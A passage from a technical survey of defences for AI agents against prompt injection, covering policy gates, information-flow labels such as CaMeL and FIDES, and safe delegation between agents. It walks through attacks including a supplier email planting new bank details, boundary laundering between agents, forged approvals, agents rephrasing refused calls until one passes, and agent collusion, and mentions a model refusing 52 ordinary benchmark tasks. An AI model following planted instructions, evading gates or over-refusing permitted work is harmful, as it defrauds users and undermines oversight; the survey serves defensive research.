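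Running the same attacks with the sandbox on and off gives better evidence that it works. In 88 usable pairs, 45 attacks ran only with the sandbox off, and none ran only with it on.

However, the system refused six of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox then blocked them because its list of permitted folders was shorter than the gate's. A company could avoid some of these refusals by making the two lists match.

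The tests also exposed four defects that design reviews had missed, two of them in the approvals. In the first, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could obtain approval and then replace the file. Two of seven versions of this attack deleted a decoy file, and none worked after the repair. Checking the file before it runs raised the share of changes after approval that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, but made no difference to disguised commands. The second defect was that approvals remained valid after use. The system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse one, and all of them once Jing made approvals single-use.

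The missing log entries were a third defect. The last was a programming error that made part of the gate crash on every request. The gate refused requests when it crashed, so the system appeared stricter than before even though that part had stopped working.

### Dividing the permission itself

Jing's gate applies a single file of 17 rules, so whoever writes that file decides what the agent may do. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) splits that power among four authorities.

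| Value | What it decides | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which tools the agent may use | The company's policy |
| Intent | How much the current task may change | The person or program that starts the task |
| Impact | How much a particular call would change | The tool's author |
| Clearance | Whether the agent may touch this particular resource | An outside service |

Impact and intent are each rated 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting or an explicit override. Scope can cap the impact of a particular tool. A call goes ahead only if the tool is in scope, its impact does not exceed the intent or any cap, and the clearance service approves the call. If an overnight job starts the accounts assistant at intent 0, the assistant can look up invoices but not pay them, regardless of any instructions in an email. If the clearance service does not respond, the gate blocks the call.

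KAIJU also withholds the gate's reasons from the model and reports only that a step has failed. Guerin and Guerin argue that a model given the reason for a refusal can rephrase the call until some version gets through. Withholding the reason matters most for shell commands, which their gate still checks by matching patterns in text, and less for rules that compare account numbers exactly, which rephrasing cannot defeat.

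Agents safely complete fewer tasks when they aren't told why an action was refused. In tests by Xu and colleagues on 100 attacked tasks, agents safely completed 9 without useful feedback, 37 with structured feedback and 55 when they could use the reason for the refusal to make a new plan. KAIJU treats a refusal like a broken tool and automatically looks for another way to finish the job. Every new attempt still has to pass the gate, but the design builds in the persistence that Anthropic blamed for much of Claude's unintended behaviour. KAIJU's evaluation measured speed and task completion, so it is unclear how well the design would hold up under attack.

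### What a policy gate cannot do

A gate enforces bad rules as well as good ones. If the company's policy lets the assistant change a supplier's bank details based on an email, the gate will approve the Hartley Print fraud and log it accurately. Santos-Grueiro's proofs have the same exception, since an incomplete policy can allow a forbidden action even when every check works perfectly.

Xu and colleagues tested their system with wrong and missing information. With correct descriptions of tools and sources, it allowed none of 9,584 unsafe test cases. It allowed 97.1% when they marked tools that change things as read-only, and 94.1% when they presented outside text as if it had the user's authority. Leaving out the organisation's own policy let through only 1.5%, so safety in these tests depended almost entirely on labelling tools and sources correctly.

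A gate that judges one action at a time misses harm caused by a combination of permitted actions. If payments above €5,000 need a manager's approval, an assistant can pay one supplier €12,600 without approval by making three payments of €4,200. A limit on the running total would catch this, but only if someone had written that rule. Similarly, an assistant may be allowed to read the payroll and to email a supplier, but it should not be allowed to email the payroll to the supplier.

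*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the payroll problem by checking the route that information takes. Its system, SEAgent, records in a graph which tools, agents and databases have passed information to one another during a task. One of its rules blocks an email if the agent has already read sensitive personal data. In AgentDojo's tests, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent.

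SEAgent also has gaps. It allows any action that no rule matches, and it assumes that agents exceed their authority only when hostile text prompts them to, which leaves out overeagerness and honest mistakes. Its rules can also be too broad for office work. One blocks important changes whenever unfiltered outside information appears earlier in the route. If the company labels suppliers' emails as unfiltered, as it should, the assistant could not pay a genuine invoice from Hartley Print after reading it.

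## Tracking which data may influence an action

A more precise rule than SEAgent's would depend on which parts of the payment to Hartley Print came from the supplier's email. If only the invoice number came from the email, and the account number came from the supplier record, the payment can be safe even though the assistant has handled a stranger's text.

Several systems designed since 2023 make this distinction by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions, labeling data with its source, and checking the labels before a tool runs. The general method, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s.

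### Two models and a set of variables

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker could take control of it at any moment. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes material between them. In the accounts assistant, the orchestrator would be the controller.

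Suppose the clerk asks for a summary of the latest email from Hartley Print:

1. The privileged model requests the email and gives the result a name, $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name, without showing the text to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller puts the real text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
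5. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the clerk.

The hidden paragraph about a new bank account reaches only the quarantined model, which may follow it and write a misleading summary but cannot call a tool. Willison allows one exception to the separation, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list such as "invoice", "complaint" or "other". The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it on, because a listed answer cannot contain an instruction.

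Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that leaks text to the privileged model undoes the protection. A hostile summary could also persuade the clerk to do something harmful herself, such as pasting data into a website.

The pattern also leaves the values an action uses unprotected, even though it protects the choice of action. Suppose the privileged model plans to pay Hartley Print and uses the quarantined model to find the account number in the email. The hidden paragraph can make the quarantined model return the fraudster's number. The money then goes to the fraudster, even though the plan is the one the clerk wanted.

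### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, addresses that gap. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a payment, the program might look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email("Hartley Print")
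account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
pay(account, 4200)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tracks how each value was derived. Every value carries a record of its sources and of who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they work as provenance labels, not as Hardy's tickets. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the arguments and their records. Here the account number came from the email, so a policy that accepts only account numbers from the supplier record will stop the payment.

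The quarantined model's job is fairly easy, so a company could run a small model on its own computers. The provider of the larger planning model would then never receive the suppliers' emails.

CaMeL's drawback is that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Nikolaou and colleagues add that it checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a plan that lacks a required approval may fail after the agent has done most of the work. Their extension checks the whole program before any tool runs. One of its rules forbids any call that sends money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source.

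### How labels combine

CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads anything. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planning model can choose each step after seeing the previous step's result. FIDES therefore has to track what that model has read.

Each piece of data has a label with two parts, written (i, R). The first part, i, is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The second, R, is the set of people who may read the data. When the system combines two pieces of data, it joins their labels:

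(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Combining trusted data (T) with other trusted data gives trusted data (T ⊔ T = T), and any combination that includes untrusted data (U) is untrusted. The ordering T ⊑ U means that trusted data may flow to places that accept untrusted data, but not the reverse. When two sources have different lists of permitted readers, only people on both lists may read the combined data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

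The model's prompt also has a label, which is the join of the labels on everything in it. Whatever the model writes receives the same label, because the system can't tell which parts of the prompt influenced the output. So a single untrusted email in the prompt makes all the model's later proposals untrusted.

FIDES uses the labels to enforce two policies:

1. **Trusted action.** A consequential call may go ahead only if the decision to make it, and its arguments, are trusted. If the decision has label ℓ and the arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, then ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ must have T as its first part.
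2. **Permitted flow.** A call may send data to a set of recipients only if all of them are among the data's permitted readers.

The permitted-flow policy limits what an attacker can steal, but it does not prevent prompt injection. For a tool that sends data, a company may require each call to satisfy both policies or only one of the two. If either is enough, a clerk can deliberately send a document to a new reader, but an attacker's email can't cause the assistant to do so.

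With these policies alone, the assistant could not pay anyone after opening an email. FIDES avoids this by hiding data in variables, as Willison proposed, but only when the data would make the prompt's label more restrictive. The planning model might receive an email's date and authenticated sender, with a variable name in place of the body. It can pass the variable to a tool, or have a quarantined model extract something from it into a new variable. It can also inspect the variable, but that adds the text to the prompt, which is untrusted from then on.

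FIDES can also account for how much information an answer could carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a company may let the assistant act on such an answer even if it came from an untrusted email.

### The email that asks for new bank details

The data in the Hartley Print case might have these labels:

| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
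|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | T | Anyone |
| Supplier record | T | Accounts staff, Hartley Print |
| Body of the email | U | Accounts staff, Hartley Print |
| Payroll | T | Payroll staff |

If the planning model reads the body of the email, its prompt becomes untrusted. Even if the email then causes the model to propose the change of bank details, the call fails the trusted-action policy because the prompt is untrusted.

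If the email body stays in a variable, the planted instruction never reaches the model. Suppose the clerk has asked the assistant to update Hartley Print's details from the email. The model proposes the change and passes the new account number as a variable. Because the account number is untrusted, the joined label is U even though the decision is trusted, and the policy gate stops the call. An employee can then phone Hartley Print to check the number.

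A genuine invoice can still be paid if every value that matters has a trusted source. The account number can come from the supplier record and the amount from a matching purchase order. The labels also solve the payroll problem. Once the assistant has read the email, it can't send the payroll to Hartley Print, which is not among the payroll's permitted readers.

However, the gate catches the false account number only if its policy checks the arguments as well as the decision. The policies Costa and colleagues used in their tests did not check arguments, so a payment to an account number taken from an email through a variable would apparently have passed. For the accounts assistant, the account number is the most important value to check.

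### The cost in unfinished tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After reviewing the benchmark's scoring by hand, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
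| Label checks, no variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The average completion rate over all 97 tasks falls from about 82% without checks to 52% with FIDES. Some of the failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names. Others result from the policy. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the agent has to read some data before it can determine what to do, and many banking tasks require it to open a file and follow the instructions inside.

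### Endorsing data instead of approving calls

When the gate stops a call, a person can approve that call or endorse a piece of untrusted data, which means declaring it trusted. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built endorsement into Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES.

Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email before a person endorses it, the agent's prompt becomes untrusted and she has to approve ten separate calls. If she endorses the email first, the email's label changes to T and the agent can complete all ten items after that single decision.

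Endorsement gives the agent much more freedom than a single approval does. If a manager endorses the email from Hartley Print after reading only the visible part, she also endorses the hidden paragraph. The screen would have to show her the full text the model will receive, and Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such screens to future work. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), endorsement applies to selected data for a defined purpose. For instance, the manager could endorse the invoice number for use in a payment without endorsing any request to change the supplier's record.

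The equivalent for secrecy is declassification, which allows more people to read a piece of data. Prudentia doesn't offer it, because whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation. A person has to approve each call that would release such information.

Prudentia also gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, which FIDES does not. The model has to explain why it needs to open a variable and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. If none of those calls is consequential, it can open the variable without asking for endorsement.

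### Counting human decisions

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests made label-based systems look worse than they are. They put the reported loss of completed tasks on AgentDojo at up to 30%, which matches the FIDES figures above. Those tests compared a protected agent that got no human help with an unprotected one that never had to wait for approval. Real products often require a person to approve consequential actions, so the unprotected agent's score leaves out a lot of the human work it would often need in practice.

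They propose two measures that count this work. HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". If vᵢ is the number of human decisions that task i needs, and there are n tasks, then:

- HITL load = the sum of vᵢ over the tasks the agent completes
- TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

Suppose an agent completes one task without help, completes another with two decisions, and fails a third. Its HITL load is 2, its TCR@0 is 1/3 and its TCR@2 is 2/3. TCR@∞ is the completion rate with unlimited help.

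The table gives the AgentDojo results for GPT-5. The basic agent needed approval for every consequential call, and the others needed it only for calls that failed a label check.

| Agent | TCR@∞ | TCR@0 | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Label checks only | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

With this model and on this benchmark, Prudentia completed as many tasks without any human help as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals.

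The result depends on the model. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 59.4% of tasks without help, compared with 70.1% for the basic agent with unlimited approvals. With GPT-4o, it did worse than FIDES. It completed 42.5% of tasks without help, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and its HITL load was 23.8, compared with 7.8. Changing models may therefore leave a company's staff with many more decisions to make, even if the policies stay the same.

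HITL load leaves out failed tasks, so an agent that fails at the harder tasks can appear to need less supervision. It should therefore be read together with the completion rate. The tests also assume that people approve every harmless call and stop every attack, but in practice people pay less attention as requests pile up.

Results were even better on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use web browsers. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no human decisions. However, the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading untrusted text. A low HITL load on AgentDojo is more impressive, because an agent can't plan some of the tasks there without reading such text.

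Prudentia's extra planning also costs money. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as label checks alone, though still less than seven US cents.

### Labels that outlast a task

Stored data needs to keep its label for as long as anyone might use it. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give an example in which a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the agent stored the details without a label, nothing shows that the account number came from outside.

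The SPA system stores the label with the data. On Tuesday the planning model receives only a description of the stored invoice, which is enough to decide whether it is relevant. The model writes a complete plan, and ordinary code traces the labels through it before any tool runs. The invoice still has its original label, so a payment to the attacker's account fails the check. SPA also tracks labels through conditions. If the plan is to pay only when an email contains the word "urgent", the payment inherits the email's label.

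On AgentDojo, with GPT-5.4 nano, turning on the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% and successful attacks from four in 949 to none. Making the whole plan before reading anything had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the checks seem to have added little protection for the number of tasks lost. But Girrens and Wang point out that the benchmark's attacks barely test the danger in the Acme example, where a stored value causes harm in a later task.

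Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, extend labels to shell commands, whose effects a gate can't reliably predict from their text. Their system, Flowsh, runs the command and watches what it does:

1. The command starts with the label of the agent's prompt.
2. Whenever the command opens a file or contacts a website, Flowsh joins that source's label to the command's label.
3. Flowsh checks each network request before sending it, since nobody can take back a request that has arrived.
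4. It holds changes to files in a separate layer until the command ends. If the labels forbid any of the changes, a person approves or rejects them all together.
5. It stores the label with every changed file, so that a command that reads the file next week inherits it.

The researchers compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that required a person to approve any action it could not guarantee was safe. Both used GPT-6.2 Sol. On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task and completed 88.2% of tasks, compared with 96.1% for the sandbox. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Flowsh needed 22.5 times fewer approvals and completed 67.8%, compared with 77.5% for the sandbox. The approver was simulated and never made a mistake.

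With nobody available to approve anything, Flowsh completed 58.8% of the office tasks, compared with 94.1% for the permissive sandbox. Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. All 51 attacks on the sandbox succeeded, while Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks against it. Once the planted text had reached the model, the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote, so this protection did not depend on the model resisting the attack.

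### When the labels are wrong

All these guarantees depend on correct labels, as in the tests by Xu and colleagues. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no list of the fields that attackers will use in its own mailbox and databases. If its staff have spent years copying account numbers from emails into the supplier record, and the company now labels the whole record as trusted, any false number already there will be trusted too.

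Labels can also be too coarse. Flowsh gives all data from one website the same label, even though a site such as GitHub carries text from both colleagues and strangers. The same problem arises inside the model's prompt. A single label for the whole prompt is safe but blocks many harmless actions, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes choosing which parts to label separately as an open challenge.

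Many existing tools supply no labels. *APPA* (2026) lets data from these tools pass through intermediate steps while the system keeps a list of the sources whose labels are missing, so that a task isn't blocked before a missing label matters. Labels must also stay attached to the data when one agent hands work to another.

Even perfect labels would not stop the assistant from confusing Hartley Print with Hartley Printing Supplies. Kolluri and colleagues accept that label checks can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not against the model's own mistakes.

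### Tasks that must act on untrusted text

Some requests require an agent to choose its actions based on text from a stranger. In an example from *Trident* (2026), a manager forwards an email from a caterer, and the user tells the agent to handle the requests in it and pay from the team account. The email contains an invoice and several requests, so the agent must learn what they are before it can plan the work. An attacker might add that the caterer's bank details have changed.

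If the system applied labels strictly, every action it took after reading the email would inherit the email's label, and the task would soon stall. *Trident* instead limits how much information from the email reaches the planning model. That model never receives the text, but it can send another model questions that have a fixed set of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit of a budget, and a choice among eight options uses three. The system keeps a running total because twenty yes-or-no answers together can distinguish more than a million cases.

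A second budget covers signals such as a refused call, which an attacker may be able to trigger. If the budgets are β and σ bits, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions, or 32 if the budgets total five bits. Every action must also satisfy the company's fixed rules. One rule allows a payment of up to $5,000, but only to an account in the company's own supplier records, so the email can influence which known supplier gets paid but can't introduce a new account. It can still inflate the amount up to the limit, because no trusted record shows what the caterer is owed.

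In tests, *Trident* completed 54% to 74% of 45 similar tasks under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded when a person was available to review calls. But the paper concedes that if a user says only "Do what Jane's email says", no policy can always distinguish what the user wanted from what an attacker added.

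## Passing work and authority between agents

The accounts assistant could also be a team of agents. A lead agent receives the clerk's request and hands parts of the work to three sub-agents, one each for the mailbox, the supplier records and the payments. Each has its own model and loop. The lead agent calls the sub-agents as if they were tools, and each treats the lead agent as its user. Dividing the work can improve security, because the agent that reads strangers' email doesn't need a bank login.

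Each handoff can lose information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a lead agent gives a sub-agent only a partial description of the user's task, and the sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The payments agent then cannot tell whether the payment request came from the clerk or from a supplier's email.

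### How data becomes an instruction

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a team of three agents and protected each one with CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. The user asks the team to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. Someone has planted an instruction in the applicant database to send the data to an outside email address. The attack then works as follows:

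1. The lead agent's planning model writes a program that will fetch the data, summarise it and pass the summary to a notification agent.
2. The database agent runs the query. Its planning model never sees the result, so the planted instruction does not affect it.
3. The lead agent stores the result in a variable, and a quarantined model summarises it. The planted instruction survives in the summary.
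4. The lead agent's program pastes the summary into a request to the notification agent, after the words "Send this summary to Julie via Slack".
5. The notification agent's planning model reads the entire request as its user's instruction. Its plan sends the Slack message and then emails the data to the attacker.

Each agent kept untrusted tool results away from its own planning model, but the lead agent included one of these results in its request, which became part of the next agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches another. The hidden paragraph in the Hartley Print email could reach the payments agent the same way, inside a request to pay the invoice.

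### Control-flow integrity

An agent has control-flow integrity if all its tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may contain branches, such as paying an invoice only if it is due by Friday. A supplier's email can then influence which branch the agent takes, but it cannot add a new step.

The team lacks this property even though each CaMeL agent has it, because text from the database changed the notification agent's plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any team of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data. They assume only that the agents can use one tool's result in a later call.

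The proof has two cases, both of which begin with the mailbox agent reading a stranger's email. If the mailbox agent has a sub-agent, some request will lead it to put text from the email into the sub-agent's instructions. If it has no sub-agent, it has a caller, and some request will lead the caller to send the text back to the mailbox agent as a new instruction. The proof shows only that some requests are dangerous. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, make the broader point that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

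Protecting each agent separately still prevents some attacks. In one attack from earlier research, text in public data tricks a database agent into querying a private database. The attack failed in all five trials against a CaMeL agent because the text could not add a query to that agent's plan.

### A separate channel for untrusted data

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which divides every request between agents into a message and a set of variables. In the accounts team, a request might look like this:

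```
payments_agent(
    message="Pay the invoice provided.",
    variables={"invoice": invoice_details},
)
```

The payments agent's planning model reads the message but not the variable's contents, which the agent's program fetches only when it runs. The software running the lead agent's program enforces this separation by rejecting any request whose message depends on a tool's output. Variables keep their provenance labels when they move to the next agent.

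To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

The 0.2% is about nine of 4,745 attacks, all cases of boundary laundering. This rate may understate the danger, because the attacks came from a benchmark for single agents and did not target the handoffs. The averages also cover models with very different results. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5.

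The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each team completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

The figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 of the 97 tasks. It refused the other 52, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

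Most of the loss comes from CaMeL itself, and the two strongest models lose the least. On this benchmark, multi-CaMeL made GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lose more than a third of the tasks they could still complete with ordinary CaMeL. The additional loss was much smaller on a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, where it averaged 3.2 percentage points.

Many failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In some cases, a sub-agent could not find what the lead agent had asked for, so it returned something similar, such as data for a different period. The lead agent's program used it anyway. If agents handling a company's invoices had this fault, they might request July's invoices, receive June's and pay them a second time.

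Like the Dual LLM pattern, multi-CaMeL on its own protects the choice of actions but not the values they use, and the tests ran without any rules about data. The guarantee covers only teams in which every sub-agent has a single caller, which excludes agents that share a memory or message one another freely. The current software can also miss an indirect influence, as when a condition in an untrusted email determines a value that the program still labels as trusted.

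### Forged approvals

Agents may also pass on a claim that someone has approved an action. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the claim is false. In the system tested, a researcher agent gathers information, a validator agent decides whether to approve the task, and an executor can then change a database of email records. The experiment consisted of three runs of the same 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

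In the first attack, the researchers replaced the validator with code that forged approvals. With no further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe task. They then added two checks at the executor. One required a signed token that was valid for one use on one task. The other compared the action with a policy that listed allowed actions and was independent of the validator's decision. With both checks in place, the executor ran none of the unsafe tasks, although it kept receiving forged approvals.

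The attacker in these tests held the key for signing tokens. When the researchers tried each check alone, in one run, the policy stopped every attack and the token stopped none. A valid signature shows only that someone with the key approved the action, not that the action is allowed. The token is mainly meant to stop attackers who don't have the key, and the tests did not measure how much it helps against them.

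The main tests used a policy that matched the correct answers, so they show that the system enforced its policy, not that it could recognise unsafe tasks. The researchers also wrote a policy by hand without using those answers, and the result was the same. This policy agreed with the answers on all 60 tasks, but the same team had written both.

In the second attack, a fake approval appeared in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, even without the executor's checks. But the fake approval also led it to reject many safe tasks, 49.1% of them in the runs with both checks on. Adding another model call to remove claims of approval before the validator saw them reduced the share of safe tasks rejected to 7.4%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the executor's checks stopped all of these.

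These rates come from one model and an unusually obvious fake, and the 49.1% rate varied widely between runs. The independent policy never takes the document as input, so its protection does not depend on how convincing the fake is.

### How authority should shrink

A sub-agent should have at most the rights that its caller and its own role have in common. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, writes a set of rights as (R, A, D, X), where R is the resources an agent may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data and X the combinations of actions that are forbidden. When one agent delegates to another, the new rights are:

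(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Passing work on can therefore never add permissions or remove prohibitions. Software outside the agents calculates which permissions and prohibitions apply. The chain starts with the clerk, so the lead agent cannot do anything that she could not do herself.

Suppose the clerk's request allows the lead agent to read email, invoices and supplier records, and to pay known suppliers up to £50,000 in total.

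| Sub-agent | Rights of its role | Rights for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read, send and delete email | Read email |
| Records | Read and change supplier records | Read supplier records |
| Payments | Read supplier records, pay known suppliers up to £10,000 each, cancel payments | Read supplier records, pay known suppliers up to £10,000 each and £50,000 in total |

The records agent can normally change bank details, but it cannot do so here because the lead agent does not have that right to pass on. The Hartley Print fraud would fail at that step. Limiting requests to shared rights also prevents a confused deputy. If the mailbox agent asks the payments agent for a payment, the gate refuses because the two agents' shared rights do not include payments.

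The overlap is only an upper limit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends granting just the resources that the subtask needs, such as the right to pay one particular invoice. In an example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), a lead agent may send contract summaries to the user or elsewhere inside the company, and it creates a sub-agent to format them. If the lead agent also tries to let the sub-agent send the summaries to an outside web address, the system refuses before the sub-agent receives any work.

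Several agents working at once can exceed a spending limit even if each one stays within it. If the lead agent starts two payments agents and gives each the full £50,000, together they can spend £100,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires that the sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than their caller has left, and that the system update the total in one indivisible step.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that no chain of delegations can increase authority if every step narrows it and a gate checks each credential. The proof relies on demanding assumptions. Each credential has to state the actual limits, not just a name such as "payments", and the gate has to be able to interpret them.

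Withdrawing authority is harder than granting it. If the clerk cancels the task and the lead agent stops, its sub-agents may keep working unnoticed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this danger. Permissions that expire after a few minutes limit the damage.

Muruaga tested the design on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, to simulate a completely compromised model. Only 18 of 609 attacks succeeded, and no attempt to transfer money or send data out did. In separate runs, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 68.8% to 58.8%, even with simulated human approvals. AgentDojo tests single agents, so the evidence for narrowing rights between agents comes from 99 scripted delegation chains, all of which gave the expected result.

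An agent with narrow rights can still misuse them. In another benchmark, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful action still succeeded, because the action was within the agent's rights and the system did not check its details. The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. Removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

### When agents approve one another

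Jing cites Microsoft guidance that describes one agent preparing a financial transaction and another validating it, which resembles the separation of duties between a clerk and a manager. However, an agent may be able to approve its own request indirectly by sending it through another agent.

Suppose the lead agent creates the payments agent and a reviewing agent, and writes the instructions for both. If an attacker uses an email to take control of the lead agent, that agent can tell the reviewer that the clerk has already confirmed the new account number. The log will show a proposal and an approval from different agents, although the same email caused both.

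The right to approve should therefore come from outside the team. Under the overlap rule, a lead agent that cannot approve payments cannot give that right to a reviewer it creates. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, lets an agent grant rights to its sub-agents but never to itself. It also supports having one agent write a program, a gate approve its exact contents, and a different agent run the program without being able to change it.

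A reviewer also needs its own source of facts, such as the supplier record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking every privileged action against current authority and never accepting an earlier agent's output as proof of permission.

A person reading the agents' messages may not detect collusion. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents could coordinate through messages that look the same as ordinary ones, even to an observer who sees everything.

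### Checks on handoffs in Claude Code

In Claude Code's auto mode, the automated reviewer checks a sub-agent's work at three points, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The reviewer reads the task description before the lead agent hands it over, and can block the task. Anthropic explains that, inside the sub-agent, the lead agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never wanted looks authorised. The reviewer has to catch such a task before the sub-agent starts, while it is still recognisable as the lead agent's own choice.

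While the sub-agent works, its actions are subject to the same rules as the lead agent's. Claude Code ignores any permission mode set in the sub-agent's definition, so the definition cannot loosen those rules.

When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer examines its actions and final report, because the sub-agent may have started following planted instructions partway through. If the reviewer finds a problem, the lead agent still gets the report, but with a security warning at the top. If the reviewer is unavailable, the lead agent gets the report with a note to verify the work.

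The return check is weaker than multi-CaMeL's rule because the lead agent's model reads the suspicious text and has to heed the warning. Any action it then proposes still goes through the usual checks.

Claude Code also has an experimental feature that lets agents message one another directly. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that the software identifies these messages to the receiving agent as coming from another agent, not the user. One agent cannot answer a permission request on the user's behalf, and the reviewer treats a relayed claim of approval as untrusted. By default, the reviewer also blocks Claude from approving its own proposed code changes.

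Some of the protection between separate sessions depends only on the model following an instruction. Anthropic tells Claude never to ask another session to do something that was refused in its own. If Claude does so anyway, the other session's permission rules still apply, but they may be looser.

Plans are an exception to the rules on approval. An agent in a team can work in read-only mode until its plan is ready and then ask the lead agent to approve it. Claude Code approves the plan automatically, without the lead agent reviewing it, so the approval is not evidence that anyone has read the plan. The agent's later edits and commands still go through the normal permission checks.

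## Plugins and the tools they bring

An agent's permissions mostly let it use tools. These tools come from plugins, which outside companies often write. A bad plugin can do harm through its code or the tool descriptions that the model reads.

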